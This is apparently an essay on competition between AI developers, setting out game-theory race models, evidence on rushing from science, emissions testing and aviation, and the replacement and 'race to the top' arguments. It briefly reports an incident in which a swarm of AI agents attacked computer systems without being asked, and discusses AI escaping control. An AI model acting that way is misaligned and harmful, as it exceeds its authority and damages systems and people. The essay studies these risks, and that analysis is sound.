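People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither cheated. The assurance game, or stag hunt, is a more hopeful model in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and cheats only because it fears being left behind.

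Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a simple test to tell the two apart. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both companies develop responsibly, *b* its payoff when only it does, *c* its payoff when only its rival does, and *d* its payoff when neither does. If the company thinks that its rival will be responsible with probability *p*, it should be responsible too when

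*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company has no selfish reason to be careful, whatever probability *p* it assigns to its rival being careful. In an assurance game, it does have one if *p* is above a certain threshold.

The 2013 model contains both games. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 that don't know their capabilities, and let each choose only between full safety and one particular cut. A team's expected payoffs are:

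| The team's choice | Small cut (to 0.9): rival is safe | Small cut: rival cuts | Large cut (to 0.5): rival is safe | Large cut: rival cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safety | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Cut | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

A team does better to make the small cut in safety whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the large cut, a team does better to stay safe if it thinks the chance that its rival will stay safe is above two-thirds. Each team in this model therefore wants to be slightly less careful than the other, and a company could sincerely say that it would never be the first to abandon safety while still taking part in a gradual decline. Outside checks would have to detect small cuts to be of much use, since a team whose rival is safe gains from small cuts but not from large ones.

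Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely: more trust, larger shared gains from cooperating, smaller losses for a company that is careful alone, smaller gains for one that takes advantage of a careful rival, and worse results if everybody cheats. A frightening shared danger can therefore encourage companies to cooperate. They also note that repeated interaction can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because a company that cheats now can expect its rivals to stop cooperating later.

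Recent models of competition between countries give similar results. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. If the benefit of being first outweighs the added danger, both accelerate. If the danger outweighs the benefit, they may still accelerate, but an agreement not to becomes more stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses payoffs close to those of the 2013 model, with 1 for a country that wins safely and 1 − *W* for one that loses safely, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *W*, the winner's advantage, has the same effect as enmity. If it is small, a country has little reason to risk a disaster to come first.

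### What changes when developers can watch and respond

In the 2013 model of the race, each team chooses its level of safety only once. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can see at least some of what their rivals are doing.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

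When both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. When both keep pace with safety knowledge, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no danger. If the risk while racing is constant, pacing together is worth more to them than racing together once the risk is above

(1 − *g*)(α − β).

For example, if racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, the threshold is a 5% annual risk of disaster. This assumes the firms care only about their own profits, and any concern for the public would lower the threshold.

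Two firms may race even when both would prefer to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends partly on the level of danger. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium of the kind they study is a race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so two firms facing the same danger might race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research and greater patience among firms both favour pacing.

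In this model secrecy is harmful. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking an understanding more attractive. The 2013 result seems to be the opposite because teams in that model choose only once, so they can use what they learn only to decide how far to cut safety. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to notice cheating and respond. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer to this second situation, so the case for openness about internal models is stronger than the case against it.

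Gan models an extreme case of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves all of them closer to danger, so they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real publication is late and incomplete, and it also helps developers outside the group, so the result is not a forecast.

### Can one careful developer slow the others?

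In the 2013 model, the value of restraint depends on whether the rival sees and believes it. If two teams are at the equilibrium where both choose a safety level of 0.5, and one moves to full safety without the other noticing, the careful team wins only one race in eight. Its expected payoff halves to 0.125, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

Now suppose the careful team can make a binding public commitment to full safety before its rival chooses. The rival's best reply is a safety level of 0.82, because it has less to gain from cutting further. The careful team wins a third of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.33, up from 0.25 when it raced. The rival's expected payoff is 0.54, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%. Armstrong and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from the rules of their model.

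*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a credible commitment can help. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when one firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too. Gan is less hopeful. In Gan's model, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone gets its rivals to slow only part of the way. The disagreement is mostly about how much one developer's restraint helps. In each model it helps somewhat, but far less than restraint by all developers.

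A developer with more rivals generally chooses less safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift effort from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to be worse off once AGI arrives. A disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda puts it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI while building it, though a merely greedy executive would behave the same way.

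The 2013 model has one exception, in which adding teams lowers the chance of disaster. This happens only when the danger is already small and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

### Testing the other assumptions

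The most important assumption is that one team wins everything. Askell and colleagues point out that AI may be a race to stay ahead that never ends, and that companies entering a market late often do better than the pioneers. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, enmity is low and so is the pressure to cut corners on safety. Competition for customers looks like this, since several developers earn large revenues at once. A race to recursive self-improvement might be different if a small lead compounded into a large one.

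In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but real developers all run powerful AI systems at the same time. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well, the race becomes more dangerous, because each developer still bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but now controls only part of the risk.

In the 2013 model, safety work prevents disasters but otherwise only slows a team down. In practice, customers also reward some safety work, so developers will do that work even in a fierce race. The model fits best where precautions mainly protect people who aren't customers.

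Safety research can even increase the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. For example, the most powerful version might have a 25% chance of causing a disaster, so both states use a weaker version with a 5% chance. Research then cuts the 25% to 15%. If both states now find the powerful version worth the risk, they switch to it, and the chance of disaster from each use triples. Economists call this risk compensation. More research would eventually bring the danger below 5%, but a modest improvement can be worse than none. This applies only if the states were holding back before the research.

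In the same paper, whether a close race is more dangerous depends on the enmity between the states and the capability of the one that is behind. When enmity is moderate, the state that is behind waits until it catches up before using the risky technology, so a close race is more dangerous. When enmity is high and that state is fairly capable, it takes the risk in order to catch up, and the danger falls once it has.

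Another assumption is that every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. Real developers disagree widely about this. If one of two equally talented developers underestimates the danger, it will take fewer precautions and so tend to win. More cautious rivals may then feel they have to take the same risk, even though they consider it foolish.

The model also leaves out courts, regulators and customers, which can limit how far competition lowers safety. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

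### When would regulation help?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, argue that rules help only when the danger falls within a certain range. In their model, developers can be safe or unsafe. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* a setback wipes out everything they have gained. Developers copy whichever behaviour has the highest payoff.

In a short race for a large prize, a group in which everyone is unsafe gets the prize *s* times as fast but keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. Safety is therefore better for the group when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But an individual developer's share of the prize depends on its rival's choice. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Safe behaviour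 therefore spreads only above a higher threshold, when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, according to Han and colleagues, a rule would do harm by delaying the benefits. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would all be better off working safely but work unsafely anyway, so a rule would help. Above 78%, they work safely without a rule. In long races, where income earned along the way matters more than the final prize, Han and colleagues find that safe behaviour often spreads without help and that society should sometimes encourage more risk.

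The thresholds shouldn't guide policy on catastrophic risk, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff and leave out harm to everyone else. A 30% risk of a failed product may be acceptable for the sake of speed, but hardly anyone would accept a 30% risk of a disaster that kills bystanders. If bystanders' losses were counted, rules could start to help at a risk far below 33%. The gap between the two thresholds is the useful part of the result, because it shows that a danger can be large enough for every developer to want a rule but too small to make any of them careful without one.

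### What the models can and can't establish

The 2013 model makes a coherent case that a sane team could risk a disaster that would ruin it too. The teams in the model dislike disaster and understand the odds perfectly, but they still run a 50% risk. The model also shows which facts would matter most, such as how much a company loses by coming second.

Real companies may not behave this way. The models assume that each player maximizes a payoff the modeller has written down, so they can't show whether a board would accept a loss to keep a promise. Many also fix the pace of safety research in advance. Fudenberg and Koh do this, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which lists it as a limitation along with its assumption of two identical players.

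Experiments can at least replace the calculating players with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gives the same game to AI models, describes the rules. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. At the end, a company may lose all its earnings, with a probability that depends on how often it chose unsafely.

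In the game, people took more risks when they fell behind. The data didn't support the prediction that the level of risk would change their behaviour, and their general attitude to risk didn't explain it either. This is mild evidence that a rival's position can matter more to people than the danger. But players' risks could ruin only themselves, not the others. People playing a short game also have no safety team, customers or regulator.

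The largest gap is that nobody has measured enmity among AI developers. In the 2013 formula, three teams with μ = 1 all choose full safety if enmity is 0.3. If enmity is 1, they choose a safety level of 0.33, and the chance of disaster is 67%. Both values are plausible for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the formula doesn't determine which is right.

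## Does competition lower safety in other industries?

Economists have measured how competition affects quality and safety in industries with much longer records than AI. Competition has led scientists to rush their work and garages to pass polluting cars in emissions tests, but US airlines kept getting safer after the government let them compete freely. Comparing these cases helps show when a race is dangerous.

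### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other scientists use to design drugs. Several teams may be working on the same protein in secret, and the first to publish gets more of the credit. The teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Outsiders can therefore compare careful and hasty work, which is rarely possible in other fields.

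In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first deposited for its protein. They couldn't observe how many rivals a team feared, so they estimated how attractive each project looked in advance. They used facts that scientists already knew, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other papers would cite the structure. They call this prediction the project's potential. It explains only about 18% of the variation in citations, but it does predict rivalry. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10% chance of being in a race between teams, compared with 6% for structures at the 10th percentile.

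Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the result. These structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the distance from the middle of a ranking to the bottom quarter. Individual lead scientists did worse work on high-potential proteins than on their other proteins, so careless scientists choosing the most glamorous projects can't explain most of the gap.

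Another possible explanation is that valuable proteins are harder to study. To test this, Hill and Stein compared other scientists with structural-genomics consortia, which had less reason to race. These publicly minded research groups aim to map as many protein shapes as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. On low-potential proteins, the quality of their structures was similar to everyone else's. On high-potential proteins, they took slightly longer, while other scientists took less time. The consortia's quality also fell as potential rose, but by much less. Hill and Stein subtracted this decline from the other scientists' decline and attribute the remaining gap of 0.4 standard deviations to competition.

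The evidence is weakest on the direct link between competition and quality. Structures that ended up in a race were hardly any worse than those that didn't. Hill and Stein reply that a recorded race is a poor measure of the competition a team feared at the time. They therefore use whether a protein is human as a stand-in for competition, because human proteins have medical uses that attract more rivals. This method gives a large effect, but it works only if structures of human proteins have no other reason to be of lower quality. The estimate also implies that going from no chance of a race to a certain race would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which can hardly be right, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

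Hill and Stein avoided some of these problems by running a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely to be working on it. Those expecting a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but they planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks. Thousands of scientists in other fields gave broadly similar answers. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but the answers suggest that a team can hurry a lot while dropping only a few checks.

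Later teams usually repeated the work and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $2.3bn to $6.6bn since 1971.

### Garages competing for drivers

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the following year, and that driver's repair business is worth far more to the garage than the test fee.

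*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

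Some of the details make cheating a more convincing explanation than differences between neighbourhoods:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't pass more of them when other garages were nearby.
- Competition raised the pass rate for cars built between 1996 and 2000, but had practically no effect on newer ones. The newer cars had to meet a stricter rule that made the test harder to manipulate.
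- Garages in their first year of testing responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

Bennett and colleagues warn that they can't definitively show cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. They also never observed a mechanic cheating. The fixed price may have made the problem worse, since it left garages with fewer honest ways to compete.

Competition probably accounts for only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies that Bennett and colleagues cite estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, although most of that evidence comes from an older kind of test. By comparison, nearby rivals led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years, or about 2% of the number of cars that failed. A garage with no nearby rivals still wants to please its customers, and it doesn't have to pay for the pollution.

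Having more reputation to lose than a garage doesn't necessarily stop a large company from cheating when competition is fierce. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that used the emissions of cars on real roads. It measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose. As with garages, the study found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

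### Airlines competing for passengers

The American airline industry provides the best evidence against the idea that competition lowers safety. The federal government controlled fares and routes until 1978. It then let airlines compete on both, and many people feared that the airlines would cut spending on maintenance and training.

Accident figures don't support the fear that competition leads airlines to neglect safety. Rose (1991) reached the same conclusion in *Fear of Flying?* after reviewing the research. On domestic jets, a passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, more than accidents in general. If airlines had neglected maintenance, one would expect the opposite.

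These comparisons are between periods, and aircraft were becoming safer anyway. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the trend of the previous two decades, so the evidence shows no visible harm from competition, but it doesn't show that competition made flying safer. One study that Rose reviews put the new airlines' risk at 1 in 870,000 flights, compared with 1 in 11.8 million for established airlines. But only 3 of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, with one fatal accident each, so a little bad luck could have caused much of the difference.

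Competition may still affect safety by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents. An operating margin five percentage points higher, for example 10% instead of 5%, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal accidents the following year. The link was strongest among smaller airlines and may not exist for the very largest. Rose says this finding alone is not a reason to support or oppose deregulation, because the effect of deregulation on profits and whether airlines were safe enough before it also matter.

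Research on profit and safety remains mixed, according to Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker's *Flying safe*. One explanation is that pressure to meet a profit target affects safety more than low profits do. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent performance. Managers may be most tempted to cut safety spending when a small cut would be enough to reach a target.

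In *Aviation Economics*, a doctoral dissertation, Sleiman (2021) found that less competition was associated with better airline safety in American data from 1995 to 2018. Sleiman measured how many passengers were injured in accidents rather than how often accidents happened. The finding is a reason to doubt that competition is harmless to airline safety, but it is not strong enough to overturn the earlier evidence.

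### How far do passengers reward safety?

Competition can improve quality if buyers notice the difference. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that car dealers and supermarkets keep more goods in stock when they have more rivals, because customers go elsewhere when an item is out of stock. Airline safety is much harder to judge, because passengers can see the seats and whether a flight is on time, but not how well the airline maintains its engines.

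A crash gives passengers some evidence about safety, and they respond to it, but not for long. In 1989 a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. On a sample of routes, about a third of travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it during the next two weeks. By the eighth week, bookings had returned to within 10% of their usual level.

Rose also describes a study that found airlines lost virtually no passengers after fatal crashes before deregulation. After deregulation, an airline that had a fatal crash lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, spread over four months. Competition may have helped here by giving worried passengers another airline to choose. But the estimate for the period after deregulation comes from just 13 accidents and is very imprecise.

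### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines know much more about aircraft than their passengers, so they should be better at rewarding a careful manufacturer. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, faulty readings from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found in its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, that great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo led Boeing to try to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if the regulator required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest wanted less training because training is expensive, and the promised discount gave Boeing a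 financial reason not to draw attention to software that might require it.

The committee also blamed mistaken engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One case can't show how often competition leads to such decisions. Boeing and Airbus had competed for decades, and flying became much safer during that time.

### The conditions that make competition dangerous

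Competition is most likely to lower safety when buyers can't tell how safe a product is or don't want to pay for safety, when firms lose a lot by coming second, and when the harm arrives late or falls on other people. Frontier AI meets each condition to some extent.

| | What buyers notice | What a careful competitor loses | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein structures** | Who published first, more than the quality scores | Credit for the discovery | Scientists who repeat the work |
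| **Emissions tests** | Whether the car passes | The driver's future business | Everyone who breathes the air |
| **Airlines** | Fares and service, and safety mostly after a crash | Money spent on safety that passengers can't see | Passengers, crew and the airline |
| **Frontier AI** | Ability, price and obvious mistakes | Customers, and possibly a lasting lead | Users for some failures, everyone for others |

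Customers can compare two AI models' abilities and prices within a day, but they can't easily tell how well a model resists misuse. Like the New York drivers, some customers would prefer fewer restrictions, because safeguards sometimes block harmless requests too.

Testing can reveal hidden dangers, but nobody has a measure of AI safety comparable to the Protein Data Bank's quality scores. Specialists broadly agree on what makes a protein structure accurate, and they can check it from the data. Without a similar measure for AI, a developer could lower its safety standards without outsiders noticing, and perhaps without fully realising it. A developer that improved its safety would also find it hard to prove this to customers.

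How much an AI developer loses by coming second is uncertain, but the loss may not need to be large to make developers rush. A companion study of the same field, Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations than the winners. If scientists cared only about citations, this would correspond to an enmity of only about 0.2 in the 2013 race model. With two teams and μ at 1, the simplest version of that model predicts full safety at such a low enmity, yet real scientists seem to hurry anyway. Perhaps they also fear for their careers, or perhaps even a mild contest makes people hurry somewhat. Either way, that several AI developers can make money at once doesn't prove that they have little reason to rush.

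This comparison is imperfect, because a team publishes a discovery once, while an AI developer releases a series of products. The developer can offer a new model to a few customers first and correct faults as they appear. That makes an early release less dangerous than a rushed experiment, if the faults show up while they are still small. Correcting faults helps much less if the developer has let people download the model, since they can keep using the faulty version.

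When an AI agent damages a customer's business, the harm resembles a plane crash, because the customer can switch to another supplier. When criminals use a model to attack strangers, the harm is more like pollution from a car that should have failed its emissions test. The airlines' safety record provides little reassurance about harm to strangers, because a crash destroys the airline's own aircraft and kills its own passengers and crew.

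Airlines have also had decades to learn from accidents that were terrible but didn't threaten society as a whole. The worst accidents that AI developers warn about would leave little chance to learn, so even effects as small as those in the garages could matter. If garages pass one extra car in a hundred, the air gets slightly worse, but a similar decline in the checks on a very dangerous AI model might allow a disaster that nobody could undo.

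Hill and Stein argue that racing lowers quality only if extra time would have improved the work. They expect extra time to help where quality comes from steady effort, but not necessarily where it depends on unpredictable breakthroughs. AI safety involves both. Another month of testing will probably uncover more faults, so a race that removes that month makes the model more dangerous. A month is less likely to produce a new method for controlling systems more capable than their makers, so a short delay might do little for that research.

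Airlines also kept a safety regulator after the government stopped controlling fares and routes. The FAA still set standards for maintenance and training and could ground aircraft. When it tightened the rules for small commuter airlines, their passenger death rate fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85. Khadivar and colleagues found in data from 70 countries that airlines had better safety records where laws were stricter and more strongly enforced. Neither result proves that regulation improved safety, but both make it risky to credit the market alone. In the United States, no agency has to certify a frontier AI model before its release, so AI developers compete without the safeguard that airlines had.

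## Can winning the race serve the public?

Where no regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer can argue that having a careful company in the lead best protects the public. If that is right, a careful developer benefits the public by racing hard and winning, and dropping out on principle would leave the race to less careful competitors. Several industry leaders make some form of this argument, and at least some of them seem to believe it.

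### Would someone less careful build it anyway?

Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Under this replacement argument, refusing to build something dangerous protects nobody if a less careful company builds it instead.

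The argument leaves out a cost, because a new competitor gives all the others a reason to hurry. A small model helps to weigh the two effects. Suppose that the other developers, left to themselves, carry a risk *R* of causing a catastrophe. A careful developer joins them and wins with probability *p*, in which case the risk is only *r*. Its entry also adds a risk *d* through haste. The total risk is then

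*pr* + (1 − *p*)*R* + *d*,

which is lower than *R* only if

*p*(*R* − *r*) > *d*.

If *R* is 20%, *r* is 10% and *p* is 0.3, the left-hand side is 3 percentage points. If *d* is 2 points, entry lowers the total risk from 20% to 19%. If *d* is 5 points, entry raises the total risk from 20% to 22%, even though the developer is half as risky as its rivals.

These terms are hard to measure. A developer's computing power and sales give a rough idea of *p*. Outsiders could estimate the gap between *R* and *r* by running the same tests on every developer's models, though today's models may be a poor guide to far more capable ones. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, concedes that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. But Amodei accepts that Anthropic has had less severe incidents similar to OpenAI's in the summer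 of 2026. In OpenAI's case, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to.

Nobody has measured *d*, but it could be large. In the simplest version of the 2013 race model, with enmity and μ both at 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) describes a finding that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. Estimating *d* from that would also require knowing how fast Anthropic's rivals would be moving if it didn't exist.

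### What if every developer's AI is dangerous?

The formula treats the careful developer's AI as a substitute for a more dangerous one. In practice, several developers run powerful systems at once, and any of them could cause the catastrophe. If the others carry a 20% risk and the newcomer adds a separate 10%, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the total risk rises from 20% to 28% even if nobody hurries. The newcomer would have to reduce its rivals' risk to about 11% to bring the total back to 20%.

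Which calculation applies depends on the danger. When a bank buys Claude instead of a less secure model, the safer product replaces the other one. But a criminal who wants help with a weapon can try every model and use the one with the weakest safeguards, and that model stays on the market however careful Anthropic is. The risk of losing control also looks mostly additive across developers, since each developer's best systems might escape.

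Amodei's partial answer is that well-built AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. For example, it could help find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. A careful developer could then reduce the danger from its rivals' models without overtaking those rivals. This defense seems more promising against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because people can update software much faster than they can vaccinate a population.

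### Do safety research and earlier cures need a leader?

Developers also say that they can't learn to make powerful AI safe without studying powerful AI. Amodei thinks that pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

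He is probably right about 2023, but his point about current models favours slowing down. If researchers still have so much to learn from the models they have, they don't yet need the next one. Safety research also doesn't require every careful group to train frontier models. Researchers need access to a recent model, but it matters much less whether the company that made it ranks first or third. Anthropic itself has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who get roughly the same access as employees.

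Amodei's argument for getting AI's benefits earlier is more personal. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, delaying the whole field even briefly would mean that many people die of diseases AI could have cured, and Jones's planner would have to weigh those deaths against the risk.

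But a developer can't fully rely on both this argument and the replacement argument. If others would build the same AI anyway, they would also help find the cures, perhaps two or three months later. One company's speed would then add only the benefit of having the cures those few months sooner, which is much smaller than the total benefit used to argue for speeding up the whole field.

### The race to the top

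Amodei's answer to the worry that another competitor only adds haste is a "race to the top". He expects market pressure to make rivals match a careful developer's practices. Rivals can also copy the safety methods it publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public scrutinise the whole industry. In his November 2026 essay, he explains that he doesn't mean hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one.

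His main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and many joined because of a particular practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

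To include this in the model, let *i* be the number of percentage points by which the developer's example lowers its rivals' risk. That matters when a rival wins, so entry now reduces the total risk if

*p*(*R* − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*i* > *d*.

| | *d* = 2 points | *d* = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| No influence on rivals | 19% | 22% |
| Rivals' risk falls by 3 points | 16.9% | 19.9% |

The table gives the total risk after entry, which is 20% without entry. Because rivals win 70% of the time, a modest influence on them reduces the risk nearly as much as the developer's own carefulness does. That influence is just enough to justify entry when *d* is 5.

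Joining the race and trying to lead it are separate decisions, though. Suppose the developer could raise its chance of winning from 30% to 50%, and that leading would also raise its influence from 3 points to 5. Together these changes would lower the risk by another 2.4 points, so trying to lead is worthwhile only if the added haste raises the risk by less than that. Amodei admits that leading both strengthens a company's influence and speeds up the field, and he calls this "a real tension". He says that Anthropic has navigated it imperfectly, but that its record still validates the strategy.

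Anthropic's statements also leave it unclear how much leading helps. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, objected to an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied in October that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. A footnote in Amodei's November essay makes a softer claim, that the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully. If the footnote is right, a company could keep much of its influence without leading.

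Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of rivals adopting a similar practice. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but others were also encouraging developers to adopt such policies. The evaluation group now called METR was promoting them, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably deserves some credit for its rivals' frameworks, but nobody can say how much.

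Embedded evaluators may become another example of such influence. Anthropic committed to them unilaterally in September 2026, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. This influence would come more through government than through recruits or customers, and the industry may not adopt what the Accord advocates. Although CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, he or she says the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That is stronger evidence than the same claim from Anthropic would be, though it is still an opinion.

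Researchers could gather better evidence by recording when each developer adopted each practice and interviewing the people who made the decisions. Anthropic could publish how often candidates named a practice and what the other company did next. Such a study should separate practices that are easy to adopt from burdensome ones, since a rival may be willing to publish a policy document but refuse to delay a model.

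If rivals copy a leader's good practices, they may also copy its retreats, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that attracts the most safety-minded candidates also leaves fewer of them for its rivals, where they might have done more good.

### The argument from China

For many people, the strongest reason to race is the fear that an authoritarian state will get there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, will give its owner a decisive military advantage, which a dictatorship could use to conquer the world and exert total control at home. He adds that a long lead is safer than a short one, because two closely matched countries would each abandon caution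 for fear of the other. Anthropic likewise argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead to shape the rules and norms for AI.

On this view, a democracy that holds back alone may end up less safe and less free. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead must cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, because factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

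Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take a different approach. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and then argue that a race to build it defeats itself:

- A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centers or chip factories in time. The leader could try to hide its project, but that would be very hard. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up and the leader gains little.
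- An AI that could overwhelm the world's armies would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. Such an advantage probably requires extremely fast progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control it.
- Whoever controlled the AI would have the same advantage over everyone else at home. An American victory meant to protect democracy could therefore end it.

In another example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and American leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. They go ahead because 10% is less than 20%.

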